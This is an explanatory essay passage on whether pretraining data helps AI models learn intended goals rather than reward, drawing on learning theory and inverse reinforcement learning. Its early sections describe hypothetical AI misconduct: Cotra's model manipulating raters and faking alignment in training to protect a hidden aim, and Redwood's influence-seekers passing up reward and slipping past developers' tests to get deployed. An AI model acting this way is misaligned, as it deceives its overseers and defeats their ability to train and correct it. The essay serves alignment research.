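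The *Appendices* also consider making the training more varied, as the maze and coin experiments suggest. The company could vary the raters' politics, knowledge and biases until their errors cancelled out. Cotra expects this to make Alex less sure what any one rater wants, and so somewhat less manipulative. She doesn't expect it to stop Alex from aiming at reward, since Alex would still know it was in training. Variety might make things worse, because asking "How can I figure out how to maximize reward in this episode?" works better than fixed habits when every task is unusual.

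Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only obvious precautions, and even under those assumptions she isn't confident of her conclusion. Training also doesn't necessarily produce the strategy that would get the most reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model does, so a model that never tries to mislead its raters is never rewarded for doing so.

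Some people have told Cotra that honest goals are simpler or more natural for a network to learn. She thinks it is risky to rely on a training method being powerful enough to produce Alex, yet reliably missing higher rewards in the one way that suits its designers. To change her mind, researchers would have to correctly predict many such failures. For example, they might take a pretrained model that recognises red, reward it for approaching red objects, and predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

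Cotra also considers that Alex might have some aim other than reward and play along in training to protect that aim. "Help humans" is then one of many aims that would produce the same behaviour. She grants that it is more likely than a random aim, because a drive to help would have earned reward early, before Alex understood its situation, but she still finds it strange to expect that aim in particular.

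### Near neighbours of reward

A model can also aim at things close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses *fitness-seekers* for models whose goal is to be selected by training, or something that leads almost directly to selection. One type aims for high reward over the whole training episode. Another aims only for a high return on its current action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, so these two types usually behave the same way. A third type, the *influence-seeker*, aims to shape what the AI does after deployment, and will give up reward to do that.

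Developers could try to distinguish them with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated container. If a model wants only reward on the current episode and believes the offer, it should give itself the maximum reward. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting might persuade the developers not to deploy it. If developers then train against what the test detects, they may remove the reward-seekers and keep the influence-seekers. Extra cases moved the CoinRun agent towards the intended goal, but here they could replace a wrong goal that developers can detect with one that they can't.

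Redwood Research gives a reason to expect simple goals of this kind. Every task reinforces a single goal that applies to all of them. Doing well in training for the sake of a distant aim takes an extra step of reasoning, and the mechanism for that step might weaken if training never uses it. Redwood reports signs of similar motives in current models, but says it's far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

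### How much weight the new goals get

As the example with 1,024 goals showed, adding rival goals does harm only if they take weight from the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that most objectives that do well in training will be unintended, because training can't distinguish the one intended objective from many others. But the number of rivals makes an unintended objective likely only if the learner spreads its weight fairly evenly among them all. The maze agent didn't spread its weight evenly, since it strongly preferred colour to shape.

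Other versions of the argument appeal to simplicity instead of numbers. Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, complains that these discussions are often vague about what simplicity means. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a precise definition from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning systems that include neural networks. After n training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers whichever solution has the lower value of approximately

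n × loss + λ × log n.

The loss is the average error per example, measured in natural logarithms. λ measures complexity, and is low when many nearby settings of the network work almost equally well. With few examples, a simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one. A solution whose loss is 0.01 higher and whose λ is 10 lower stays ahead until about 9,100 examples.

Labels can't separate two goals that agree on every case when the goals come from an explicit list. But the formula also implies that in a network, if two solutions fit equally well, the simpler one's lead keeps growing as n increases.

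Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the case in which the simple solution is misaligned. They note that real training need not follow the Bayesian ideal, and the formula doesn't determine which goal is simpler. Defenders of pretraining can reply that the intended goal is simpler. The internet contains far more text about people helping each other than about reward models, and a model whose goal is to help can pursue it directly, without first working out what a grader will think. On the numbers above, the intended goal would then stay ahead for the first 9,100 labels, despite failing to predict the raters' mistakes. After that, the grader-based goal would overtake it, which is a version of Wentworth's narrow window.

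The counter-reply is that the label supports the grader-based goal wherever the two goals disagree, and these cases count more when the learner trusts its labels more. Seven shared mistakes were enough to overcome a thousandfold disadvantage when the learner assumed 75% accuracy. If it assumes 99% accuracy, two are enough, because each mistake multiplies the grader-based goal's relative weight by 99.

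Christiano and colleagues think this problem may be easier to fix than the learner's inductive bias. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is sure it's worse than an alternative, and could train an AI critic to point out where the person might be wrong. They calculate that if 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, the training can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. If the labels are assumed to be 99% accurate and the intended goal starts out a thousand times as likely as its rival, one mistake in 10,000 labels leaves it about ten times as likely, and ten mistakes leave it with practically no chance.

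World data could help here even if the rest of this view is right. If pretraining cut the labels needed from 10,000 to 100, raters could make a hundred times as many mistakes per label without causing more harm. However, Christiano and colleagues warn that how labels are saved matters. Letting the reporter share the predictor's machinery might make it quicker to train but also bias it towards imitating people.

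Developers can also change which goals earn the most reward. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting, which Anthropic used when it openly asked Claude to cheat during training. A model that wants to follow instructions then loses little or no reward by following them.

Raters' mistakes also don't have to produce a goal about raters. If raters overrate confident answers, a model can earn the extra reward with a goal of helping and a habit of sounding sure. Redwood Research calls such patchworks of motives kludges and includes them among the ways for a model to do as well as possible in training. A patchwork has a short description when raters have a few consistent biases, but if they have thousands of unrelated ones, a single goal that refers to the grader is shorter to describe, at least for a learner that already has a detailed model of its grader.

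## The view that world data helps only when it is linked to the goal

The first two views disagree about which goals a good world model favours. Learning theorists have worked on the more basic question of why facts about the world should favour any goal at all. They study *semi-supervised learning*, in which a learner gets a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their main finding is that unlabelled examples greatly reduce the number of labels needed only if the examples are linked to the rule that labels them.

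In their theorems, an input might be a photograph, a web page or a chatbot's response, and a labelling rule labels each input yes or no. The rule represents the intended goal, the labels are the reward data, and the unlabelled inputs are the world data. Unlabelled inputs show which inputs are common and which resemble each other, but not which should get a yes.

*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) describes an argument by Seeger for why a link is necessary. Suppose the distribution of inputs and the labelling rule are drawn independently. By Bayes' rule, unlabelled inputs then change a learner's beliefs about the distribution but not about the rule. If someone labels photographs by tossing a coin, a million unlabelled photographs won't help predict the next label. At the other extreme, if the distribution of inputs determined the rule completely, a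 learner that knew the connection would need no labels.

### Naming clusters

Castelli and Cover proved a classic positive result in 1995 and continued the work in 1996. In their setting, as Mey and Loog describe it, one of two labels is picked first, and an input is then drawn from that label's distribution. Unlabelled inputs therefore come from a mixture of two distributions, which may overlap. Castelli and Cover assume that a learner with unlimited unlabelled inputs can identify both distributions exactly. The learner then needs labelled inputs only to find out which distribution goes with which label.

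With n labels, the learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most about

(2√(q(1 − q)) × ∫√(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx)ⁿ,

where q is the share of inputs with the label "yes", and f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the two clouds. The integral measures their overlap, from 0 if they share no points to 1 if they are identical. For two equally common bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, the bracket comes to about 0.61, so each extra label cuts the bound by 39%. At four standard deviations it comes to about 0.14. Without an assumption of this kind, the excess error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many labels.

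When raters make mistakes, the learner needs more labels, but the pattern doesn't change. Suppose a chatbot's responses form two clusters, direct answers and evasions. The learner assumes that one cluster is good and the other bad, and raters who are right 75% of the time label some of the responses. Every label is then a vote on which cluster is good, since calling an evasion bad supports the same conclusion as calling a direct answer good. The majority is wrong 25% of the time after one label, 3.4% after 11 labels, 0.6% after 21 and 0.1% after 31.

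If the raters were right only 51% of the time, the learner would need more than 8,000 labels to get the risk down to 3.4%. Exponential improvement therefore requires a clear majority label in each cluster. It also requires a lot of world data. Mey and Loog describe a version by Rigollet in which the learner has to find the clusters from a finite sample. In that version, the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow exponentially with the number of labels for the error to keep falling exponentially.

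Balcan and Blum (2010) object in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* that results like Castelli and Cover's essentially assume that the inputs have only one natural division. Real documents divide by topic, tone, language and accuracy, among other things, and designers might care about any of these. If the inputs form a thousand clusters and each could independently be good or bad, labeling them all takes 1,000 bits instead of one.

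### Ruling out rules that don't suit the inputs

Balcan and Blum allow for many possible divisions by asking designers to state how they expect the rule to relate to the inputs. Designers express this as a *compatibility function* χ(f, x), which gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a rule f suits an input x, without using the input's label. The rule's compatibility is its average score over all inputs, and its "unlabelled error rate" is 1 minus that average.

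For instance, if designers expect a gap between good and bad inputs, they can give a rule a score of 0 on every input close to its boundary. In another example, called *co-training*, the words on a web page and the words in links to that page should each show what kind of page it is. A pair of rules, one for each set of words, gets a 1 when the two agree about a page and a 0 when they don't. The learner can check for agreement on millions of unlabelled pages.

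Suppose the true rule belongs to a finite class C and is fully compatible. Balcan and Blum prove that a learner gets its error down to ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has

- (ln|C| + ln(2/δ)) / ε unlabelled inputs, and
- (ln|C′| + ln(2/δ)) / ε labels,

where |C| is the number of rules in the class and C′ contains only those with an unlabelled error rate of at most ε. The unlabelled inputs shrink the class, and the labels only have to pick a good rule from what remains.

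For a class of about a million rules (2^20), the formula requires 352 labels to get at most 5% error with 95% confidence if every rule is compatible. If only 100 rules are compatible, it requires 166. Discarding 99.99% of the rules saves only about half of the labels because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of compatible rules. Each halving of that number saves about 14 labels.

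World data saves more labels when the remaining rules also differ sharply from each other, since one label can then separate them. Balcan and Blum show that one labelled example can be enough in co-training if the rules are linear and the two sets of words are independent once the label is known.

The saving depends on how well the true rule fits the designers' expectation and how many other rules that expectation excludes. If the inputs are spread evenly through a ball, no rule's boundary falls in a gap, so expecting a boundary in a gap excludes nothing. If the true rule is incompatible with a share t of the inputs, the learner has to keep every rule with an unlabelled error rate up to t + 2ε. In the example, the learner would also need about 14,600 unlabelled inputs instead of 352.

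Wentworth similarly hopes that a few labels could point to a concept the learner already has. Balcan and Blum compare their approach to a Bayesian prior over how rules and inputs relate. A pretrained network's inductive bias has much the same effect as such a prior, but the network's designers didn't write that bias down and can't easily look up how compatible it makes their intended goal.

Pretraining can also add rules as well as exclude them. A learner that can only draw straight boundaries may fail on the raw inputs but succeed once pretraining has turned them into better features. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2016), in *A Modular Theory of Feature Learning*, give four conditions that together guarantee a low error after this kind of training:

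- the inputs have some structure, such as clusters
- the labels share that structure
- the first learner captures it in its features
- the second learner can use those features.

Researchers can check the first condition on unlabelled data and the last two by analysing the learners. McNamara and colleagues leave the second condition, the link, to the judgment of a subject expert.

### What remains without a link

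Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked how many fewer labelled examples a learner would need if it knew the entire distribution of inputs but nothing about how it relates to the labels. Their simplest case is a threshold on a line, such as the pass mark of an exam. A learner with only labelled scores can set the mark at the lowest score it has seen pass. A learner that also knows how the whole population scored can do better by choosing the mark that splits the people between the highest known fail and the lowest known pass in half.

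For 5% error with 95% confidence, their bounds guarantee that 60 labels are enough for the first learner and 37 for the second. The ratio approaches two as the required confidence rises, and they prove that no learner can use the distribution to save appreciably more than that.

If the line of scores were made of rubber, we could stretch it until the scores were evenly spread, whatever their original distribution, and a pass mark would still be a pass mark. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the distribution where the mark is. Even if the scores fall into two clumps, an examiner can put the mark in the middle of one.

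Ben-David and colleagues found a similar limit for rules made of several intervals when the labels are noisy. They conjectured that every class of rules has a constant that limits the saving for all input distributions, when the comparison uses the hardest rule in the class.

Later work partly confirmed this. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, credit Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) with showing that the saving is at most roughly the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. Mey and Loog note that the conjecture fails for some classes with infinite VC dimension, and that the case of noisy labels and finite VC dimension was still open in 2020.

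Golovnev and colleagues show that the saving can grow with the VC dimension. In their example, each input is a list of n yes/no features, and the rule copies one of them. One feature is "yes" half the time, and each of the others is "yes", say, 1% of the time. Any two rare features agree on at least 98% of inputs, so a learner that knows these frequencies only has to decide whether the rule copies the common feature or a rare one, and the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on n.

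A learner that doesn't know the distribution has to search for a feature that matches the labels, and some wrong features match by chance. If there are a million features and the rule copies the common one, about one wrong feature still matches after six labels, three of them "yes". With a trillion features, about one still matches after twelve labels. Squaring the number of features, n, only doubles the labels needed, so the advantage of knowing the distribution grows as log n.

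Golovnev and colleagues prove that when the class contains every possible rule, knowing the distribution doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Any learner that fits its labels needs no more of them than the best learner that knows the distribution, if it is allowed twice the error and twice the chance of failure. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations, and designers might want any combination of yes and no across them. After 500 of the situations are labeled, the right answers for the other 500 are as uncertain as before, however well the learner understands those situations. A world model can reduce the number of labels needed only if some combinations are more likely than others.

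A "constant" saving can still be large. In an example from Mey and Loog, two classes of points lie on two spheres, one inside the other. Unlabelled points can reveal the spheres, so one label for each is enough. A learner with only labelled points needs more of them as the number of dimensions rises, and the gap can grow without limit. But this saving also assumes that the data is linked to the goal, since all the points on a sphere must share the same label.

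World data can also help a little when it contains no information about the rule, because a learner's error rate depends on which inputs are common. Mey and Loog explain that if the learner can represent only crude rules, it can use unlabelled data to be most accurate on the inputs it will encounter most often.

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, warn that no finite sample can provide full knowledge of the distribution. They prove that a fixed supply of unlabelled inputs can't turn a problem that is unlearnable from labels into one with a guaranteed low error. If it could, a learner could get the same supply by collecting more labelled examples and ignoring their labels, so the problem would have been learnable from labels after all. However, this argument doesn't account for labels costing far more than unlabelled inputs.

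### Savings that unlabelled data can certify

Two recent papers study when a learner could know in advance that its world data will reduce the number of labels it needs. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) considers a class of rules that each give nearly all inputs the same label. Suppose there are a million inputs and at most 1,000 exceptions. If all inputs are equally common, a learner can see one label, guess it everywhere, and be wrong at most 0.2% of the time on average. If the exceptions come up often, the same strategy can fail badly. Checking that the inputs are spread evenly enough to guarantee an error this low takes on the order of 1,000 unlabelled examples, so the learner may do very well from one label without being able to know it.

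Dughmi and Pour therefore count only savings that a *certifier* could confirm. A certifier estimates the learner's error from unlabelled inputs, and its estimate must never be too low on average, whatever the distribution. If a learner designed for one distribution has a certifiable guarantee with m examples, an ordinary supervised learner with no information about the distribution can nearly match this guarantee with on the order of m² labels. In general, it can't do substantially better.

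The sequel, *Relatively Smart II* (2026), shows that unlabelled data can make up the whole difference. A semi-supervised learner needs only m labels, plus on the order of m² unlabelled inputs. Ignoring constants, 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled inputs could then replace 10,000 labels.

This is an unusually strong result in favour of world data, but Dughmi and Pour also prove that no efficient general-purpose method can achieve it. They consider learners that can explore the class only by asking which rule makes the fewest mistakes on a set of examples. Such a learner can't get close to the full saving with any reasonable number of questions, even if it knows the exact distribution of inputs. World data can therefore contain enough information to replace most of the labels even when the learner has no practical way to use it. A method built for one particular class might still achieve the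 saving.

The certificates also rely on an assumed link between the data and the goal. Dughmi and Pour assume that the true rule belongs to a known class, and the certifier checks only how the inputs are distributed. Similarly, developers could confirm from text alone that responses form clear clusters, but not that the clusters match what they want.

### When labels cause inputs

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) offers a way to predict when a link exists. It assumes that the way a cause produces its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. For example, the cell's machinery for splicing genetic sequences probably works the same way whichever sequences a species has.

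If the input causes the label, more unlabelled inputs only show how often each input occurs. They give no information about how inputs produce labels, which is what the learner has to estimate. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning is pointless in this case.

If the label causes the input, unlabelled inputs can help. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces an image of a 7. The overall distribution of images is then

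P(image) = sum over digits of P(digit) × P(image given digit).

Each digit produces its own cluster of images, so the unlabelled images contain information about the rule that connects images to digits. This is Castelli and Cover's setting, in which the label comes first. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that we would also expect co-training's independence assumption to hold if the label causes both sets of words.

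The inputs to a single problem can include both causes and effects of what is being predicted. Mey and Loog observe that in medicine, some features cause an illness and others are its symptoms. They describe a method from *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) that uses unlabelled data only for effects such as symptoms.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction against other researchers' published results. In one comparison, they sorted data sets by causal direction before analysing the results. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven data sets where the label was a cause of some of the inputs (p = 0.0156, the lowest p-value this two-sided test can give with seven data sets). In the nine data sets where the inputs caused the label, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). Both groups of data sets are small, and the researchers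 sorted them by judgment. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing.

These experiments predicted things like digits and diagnoses, so extending this argument to goals is an inference. People's values partly cause what they write and do, so text should contain evidence of those values, much as an image of a handwritten digit contains evidence of the digit its writer had in mind, though how much behaviour reveals about goals is a separate question. If a designer instead decides that good answers contain an even number of commas, earlier text contains no evidence of that decision. Pretraining can teach a model what a comma is, but gives it no reason to favour even numbers over odd ones.

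In a preference comparison, a rater reads a response and then judges it, so the input causes the label, and unrated chatbot responses should be of little help in predicting how raters judge. But raters' values share a history with the values of the people who wrote the training text. Schölkopf and colleagues group data with a hidden common cause with data where the label causes the input, because unlabelled inputs may be informative in both cases. Human text should therefore help a model predict raters' verdicts to the extent that writers and raters share values.

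This link doesn't clearly favour the intended goal over the rival goal of pleasing the rater. People also write to win approval, so text reflects what readers approve of as well as what is good for them. The causal argument gives a reason to expect pretraining to favour human goals over arbitrary ones, but much less reason to expect it to favour the intended goal over other human goals.

### When the assumption is wrong

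World data can do harm if a learner relies on a link between the data and the goal that doesn't exist. Many semi-supervised methods assume that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even when each class forms a single cluster. In one example, the "no" inputs follow a narrow bell curve and the "yes" inputs a wide one. The best boundary is where the curves cross, with an error of about 17%, while a boundary at the point with the fewest inputs has an error of about 21%. In another example, with clusters of a different shape, placing the boundary this way doubles the error.

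More unlabelled data makes this problem worse, because it lets the learner locate the wrong boundary more precisely. If the two bell curves are equally wide and their centres are two standard deviations apart, the best boundary is where inputs are densest, and the learner is least likely to put it there.

Extra labels don't necessarily help either. A learner may discard every rule that seems incompatible with its unlabelled data and be left with none that comes within ε of the true one. Ben-David and colleagues point out that its error can then never fall below ε, however many labels it gets. A learner that ignored the unlabelled data could have succeeded with a modest number of labels.

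As a safeguard, Balcan and Blum suggest ranking rules instead of discarding them. The learner makes one ranking using its unlabelled data and another without it, then merges them by taking rules from each in turn. If the assumption is right, the true rule comes up early in the first ranking, and if it's wrong, the second ranking limits the damage. At the 5% error used earlier, the merged ranking needs at most 20 more labels than the better ranking would have needed alone.

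A pretrained network is closer to the ranking than to the hard cut if its inductive bias gives every candidate goal some weight. Suppose it starts with a thousand times more weight on "be polite" than on "be honest", because polite text is common and easy to recognise. Designers who want honesty would then need about 10 more bits of evidence than if the two goals had started with equal weight. That evidence has to come from cases where the honest answer is impolite.

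## Whether behaviour and the state of the world reveal goals

People's values partly cause what they do, so records of their behaviour should contain traces of those values. Most such records are world data. Anyone watching a video of commuters catching a bus can guess that they want to get somewhere, and a learner that could make such guesses reliably might need far fewer labels.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

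*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists have long worked on the same problem, because knowing people's preferences lets them predict the effects of untried policies. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16–24%.

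Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since all behaviour is then equally good. They suggest picking a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That excludes the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb that the behaviour gives no evidence for.

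Other members of the set look like real goals. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the optimal policy stays the same if the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is a *potential*, any assignment of numbers to states that gives zero to states where the episode ends. This change is called *potential-based shaping*. It adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so over a whole journey only the starting state's potential is left, and every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount.

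Suppose a commuter has three possible states, which are home, bus stop and office. At home she can stay or walk to the stop, and at the stop she can board the bus to the office or walk home. Her true reward is 10 for reaching the office, which ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The bus stop has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
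|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to stop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stop to office | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Stop to home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

She would behave in exactly the same way under both rewards, although the shaped one makes her seem to love reaching the bus stop and care nothing for the office. Under both, the trip to work is worth 9 from home, and at the stop, boarding is worth 1.9 more than going home and coming back. Her behaviour would still be the same if she sometimes made mistakes, and made them less often when they lost her more reward.

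Recent work confirms that more data of this kind doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that when people choose better actions more often but not always, their behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula for the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. For any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward makes those values correct and the observed behaviour optimal. To choose between these rewards, the paper adds a prior preference for simply structured ones, such as those that are zero in most places.

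### What each kind of data leaves open

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the reward. If an assistant only has to get this commuter to work by this bus, either reward will do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even when the learner has unlimited data.

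| Data | What the learner still can't determine |
|---|---|
| All the best actions of a perfect planner | How much better those actions are than the others |
| The choices of a planner who makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for moves nobody can reach |
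| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for moves that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Also the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, their relative sizes |

In the last two rows, noisy comparisons determine more than perfect ones because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often people choose one option over another reveals the difference in reward between them. If people instead always choose A over B and B over C, the learner can't tell whether they would swap a certain B for a coin toss between A and C. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real people rarely fit such models exactly.

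Comparisons of fragments, which are reward data, leave much less about goals undetermined than ordinary behaviour, which is mostly world data. This is because a rater can compare one step with another, whereas a commuter's choices reveal only which whole plan she prefers. This suggests that labels supply information about goals that more observation of one environment cannot.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose a learner has attached the shaped rewards to the commuter's actions, giving 9 for walking to the stop and 0 for boarding the bus. Then the route changes so that the bus takes its passengers back home. The commuter would stay at home, but an assistant acting on the learned reward would walk to the stop for a reward of 9, ride home for a reward of 0, and repeat this forever. Full shaping would subtract 10 for the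 ride home, but nobody had ever taken a bus from the stop to home, so no behaviour could have shown the learner that penalty. In general, if rewards can depend on where an action leads, such data puts essentially no limit on the learned reward wherever the dynamics have changed. Unlimited observation of one environment therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour after a distribution shift.

### Watching people in more than one environment

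Observing the same person in different surroundings removes much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is worth something and roughly how much.

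Amin and Singh assume that rewards attach to states. This rules out the commuter's shaped reward, because she loses 10 for arriving home from the stop but nothing if she was already home. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs few environments. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once, halving the candidates for the best state each time. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 21 environments.

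The result still does not rule out the zero reward or fix the units of reward, and it requires an agent that always acts optimally. Few experimenters can rearrange the world like this. In a test with 10-by-10 mazes, Amin and Singh let the experimenter change only the walls. The largest reward was 10, and even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour and feedback reveal how someone values a feature only if the available paths differ in it. If every path through a building crosses the same carpet, a person's route doesn't show whether they like carpet. Internet data covers an enormous range of human situations, so it is much better in this respect than any single environment. But nobody chose those situations to distinguish between candidate goals,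 and there may be no informative examples for a goal that matters mainly in situations no human has been in.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an arrangement that needs less reward data. An agent acts for a person in one task after another and gets a demonstration only when it does something the person wouldn't have done, so it uses reward data only where its current guess about the person's goals has failed.

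### When people may be irrational

All these results assume that people choose well, or at least that better options tempt them more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. Observers see only the result, p(R). At least five pairs fit the commuter who goes to work every day:

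- She plans well and wants to reach the office.
- She wants to avoid the office and plans as badly as possible, so she always picks what is worst for her.
- She wants nothing, and going to the office is simply what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action she actually takes and 0 for any other, and always takes the best immediate reward.
- She loses 1 for each action she actually takes, and always takes the worst immediate reward.

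The second pair negates both the planner and the reward in the first. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. This holds in every environment, so watching people in more environments cannot distinguish the two pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all five pairs still fit that behaviour.

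When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that preferring simple pairs favours the wrong ones. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The last three pairs on the list consist of that description plus a few lines of code, so they are about as short as a pair can be.

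The right pair probably has to be longer, because it contains judgments that the behaviour doesn't settle. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. A correct account has to state how much of the price was bias and how much was taste for each good. Armstrong and Mindermann give further evidence that such judgments vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, but they call this part of the argument a conjecture.

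Suppose the right pair takes 100 more bits to describe than the pair in which she wants nothing. A learner that halves a pair's starting weight for every extra bit gives the right pair 1/2^100 as much weight, and observing more behaviour doesn't change the ratio. The pair with everything reversed is only a couple of minus signs longer than the right one, so it starts with nearly as much weight.

This argument may also apply to text. Writing "I'd like to get to work on time" is behaviour, and a perfectly bad planner who hated work would write it too. Similarly, one label comparing two answers would be enough to choose between R and −R if the learner knew that raters usually pick what they prefer, but a rater who plans as badly as possible would pick the answer they like less. The assumption that raters are right 75% of the time is therefore what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*,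 a claim about people's planners or rewards that observation alone can't supply.

### Adding assumptions about how people plan

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This rules out all the perversely bad planners, but it can mislead a learner about ordinary weaknesses. If someone who wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette every morning, a learner that treats all mistakes as random becomes more certain each day that she wants to smoke.

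Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and a changing preference for immediate rewards. This can work if the learner's list of biases is about right. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent, which they call a promising first try.

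In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. Each declaration rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that fit all the demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the rewards a perfect demonstrator would have left possible, even if no demonstrator is close to perfect, so long as the demonstrators' behaviour covers enough situations. But the method relies heavily on the declarations, which are a compact form of reward data because somebody has to know how well each demonstrator does by the standard of the true goal.

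A learner could also look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. Either she wants his money and has inferred from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has inferred from his confidence that she will lose. Examining her mental decision procedure would show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

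People often agree when they guess one another's preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. Defenders of pretraining can build their best reply on this. Human text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour ("he only said that because he was tired"), and a model that predicts such explanations well has to learn the assumptions behind them. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only what follows from behaviour and simplicity. Designers would still have to get the model to act on those assumptions, which could take little reward data if Wentworth is right about pointing to concepts a model already has.

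### What an unbroken vase shows

If a learner assumes that people are roughly rational, even a snapshot of the world can contain a lot of information about their goals. AIhub gives the example of a house of cards. Nobody needs to be told not to knock it down, because a house of cards doesn't form by chance, and whoever built it must have cared about it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers people's preferences from the state of an environment they have been acting in. In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, and infers that she has been avoiding it.

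Some made-up numbers show how much evidence this could provide. Suppose that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would knock it over on half of her trips across the room. The chance of it surviving ten trips would then be 1 in 1,024, whereas it would certainly survive if she always avoided it. Finding it intact therefore gives the robot 10 bits of evidence that she avoids it rather than doesn't care, as much as ten perfect comparisons, without any labels. The robot does need a world model to estimate how often a careless person would have broken the vase. If the vase stands where Alice never goes, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

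The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, scores each possible reward by

P(state now | reward) = sum over every past that leads to this state of P(past | reward),

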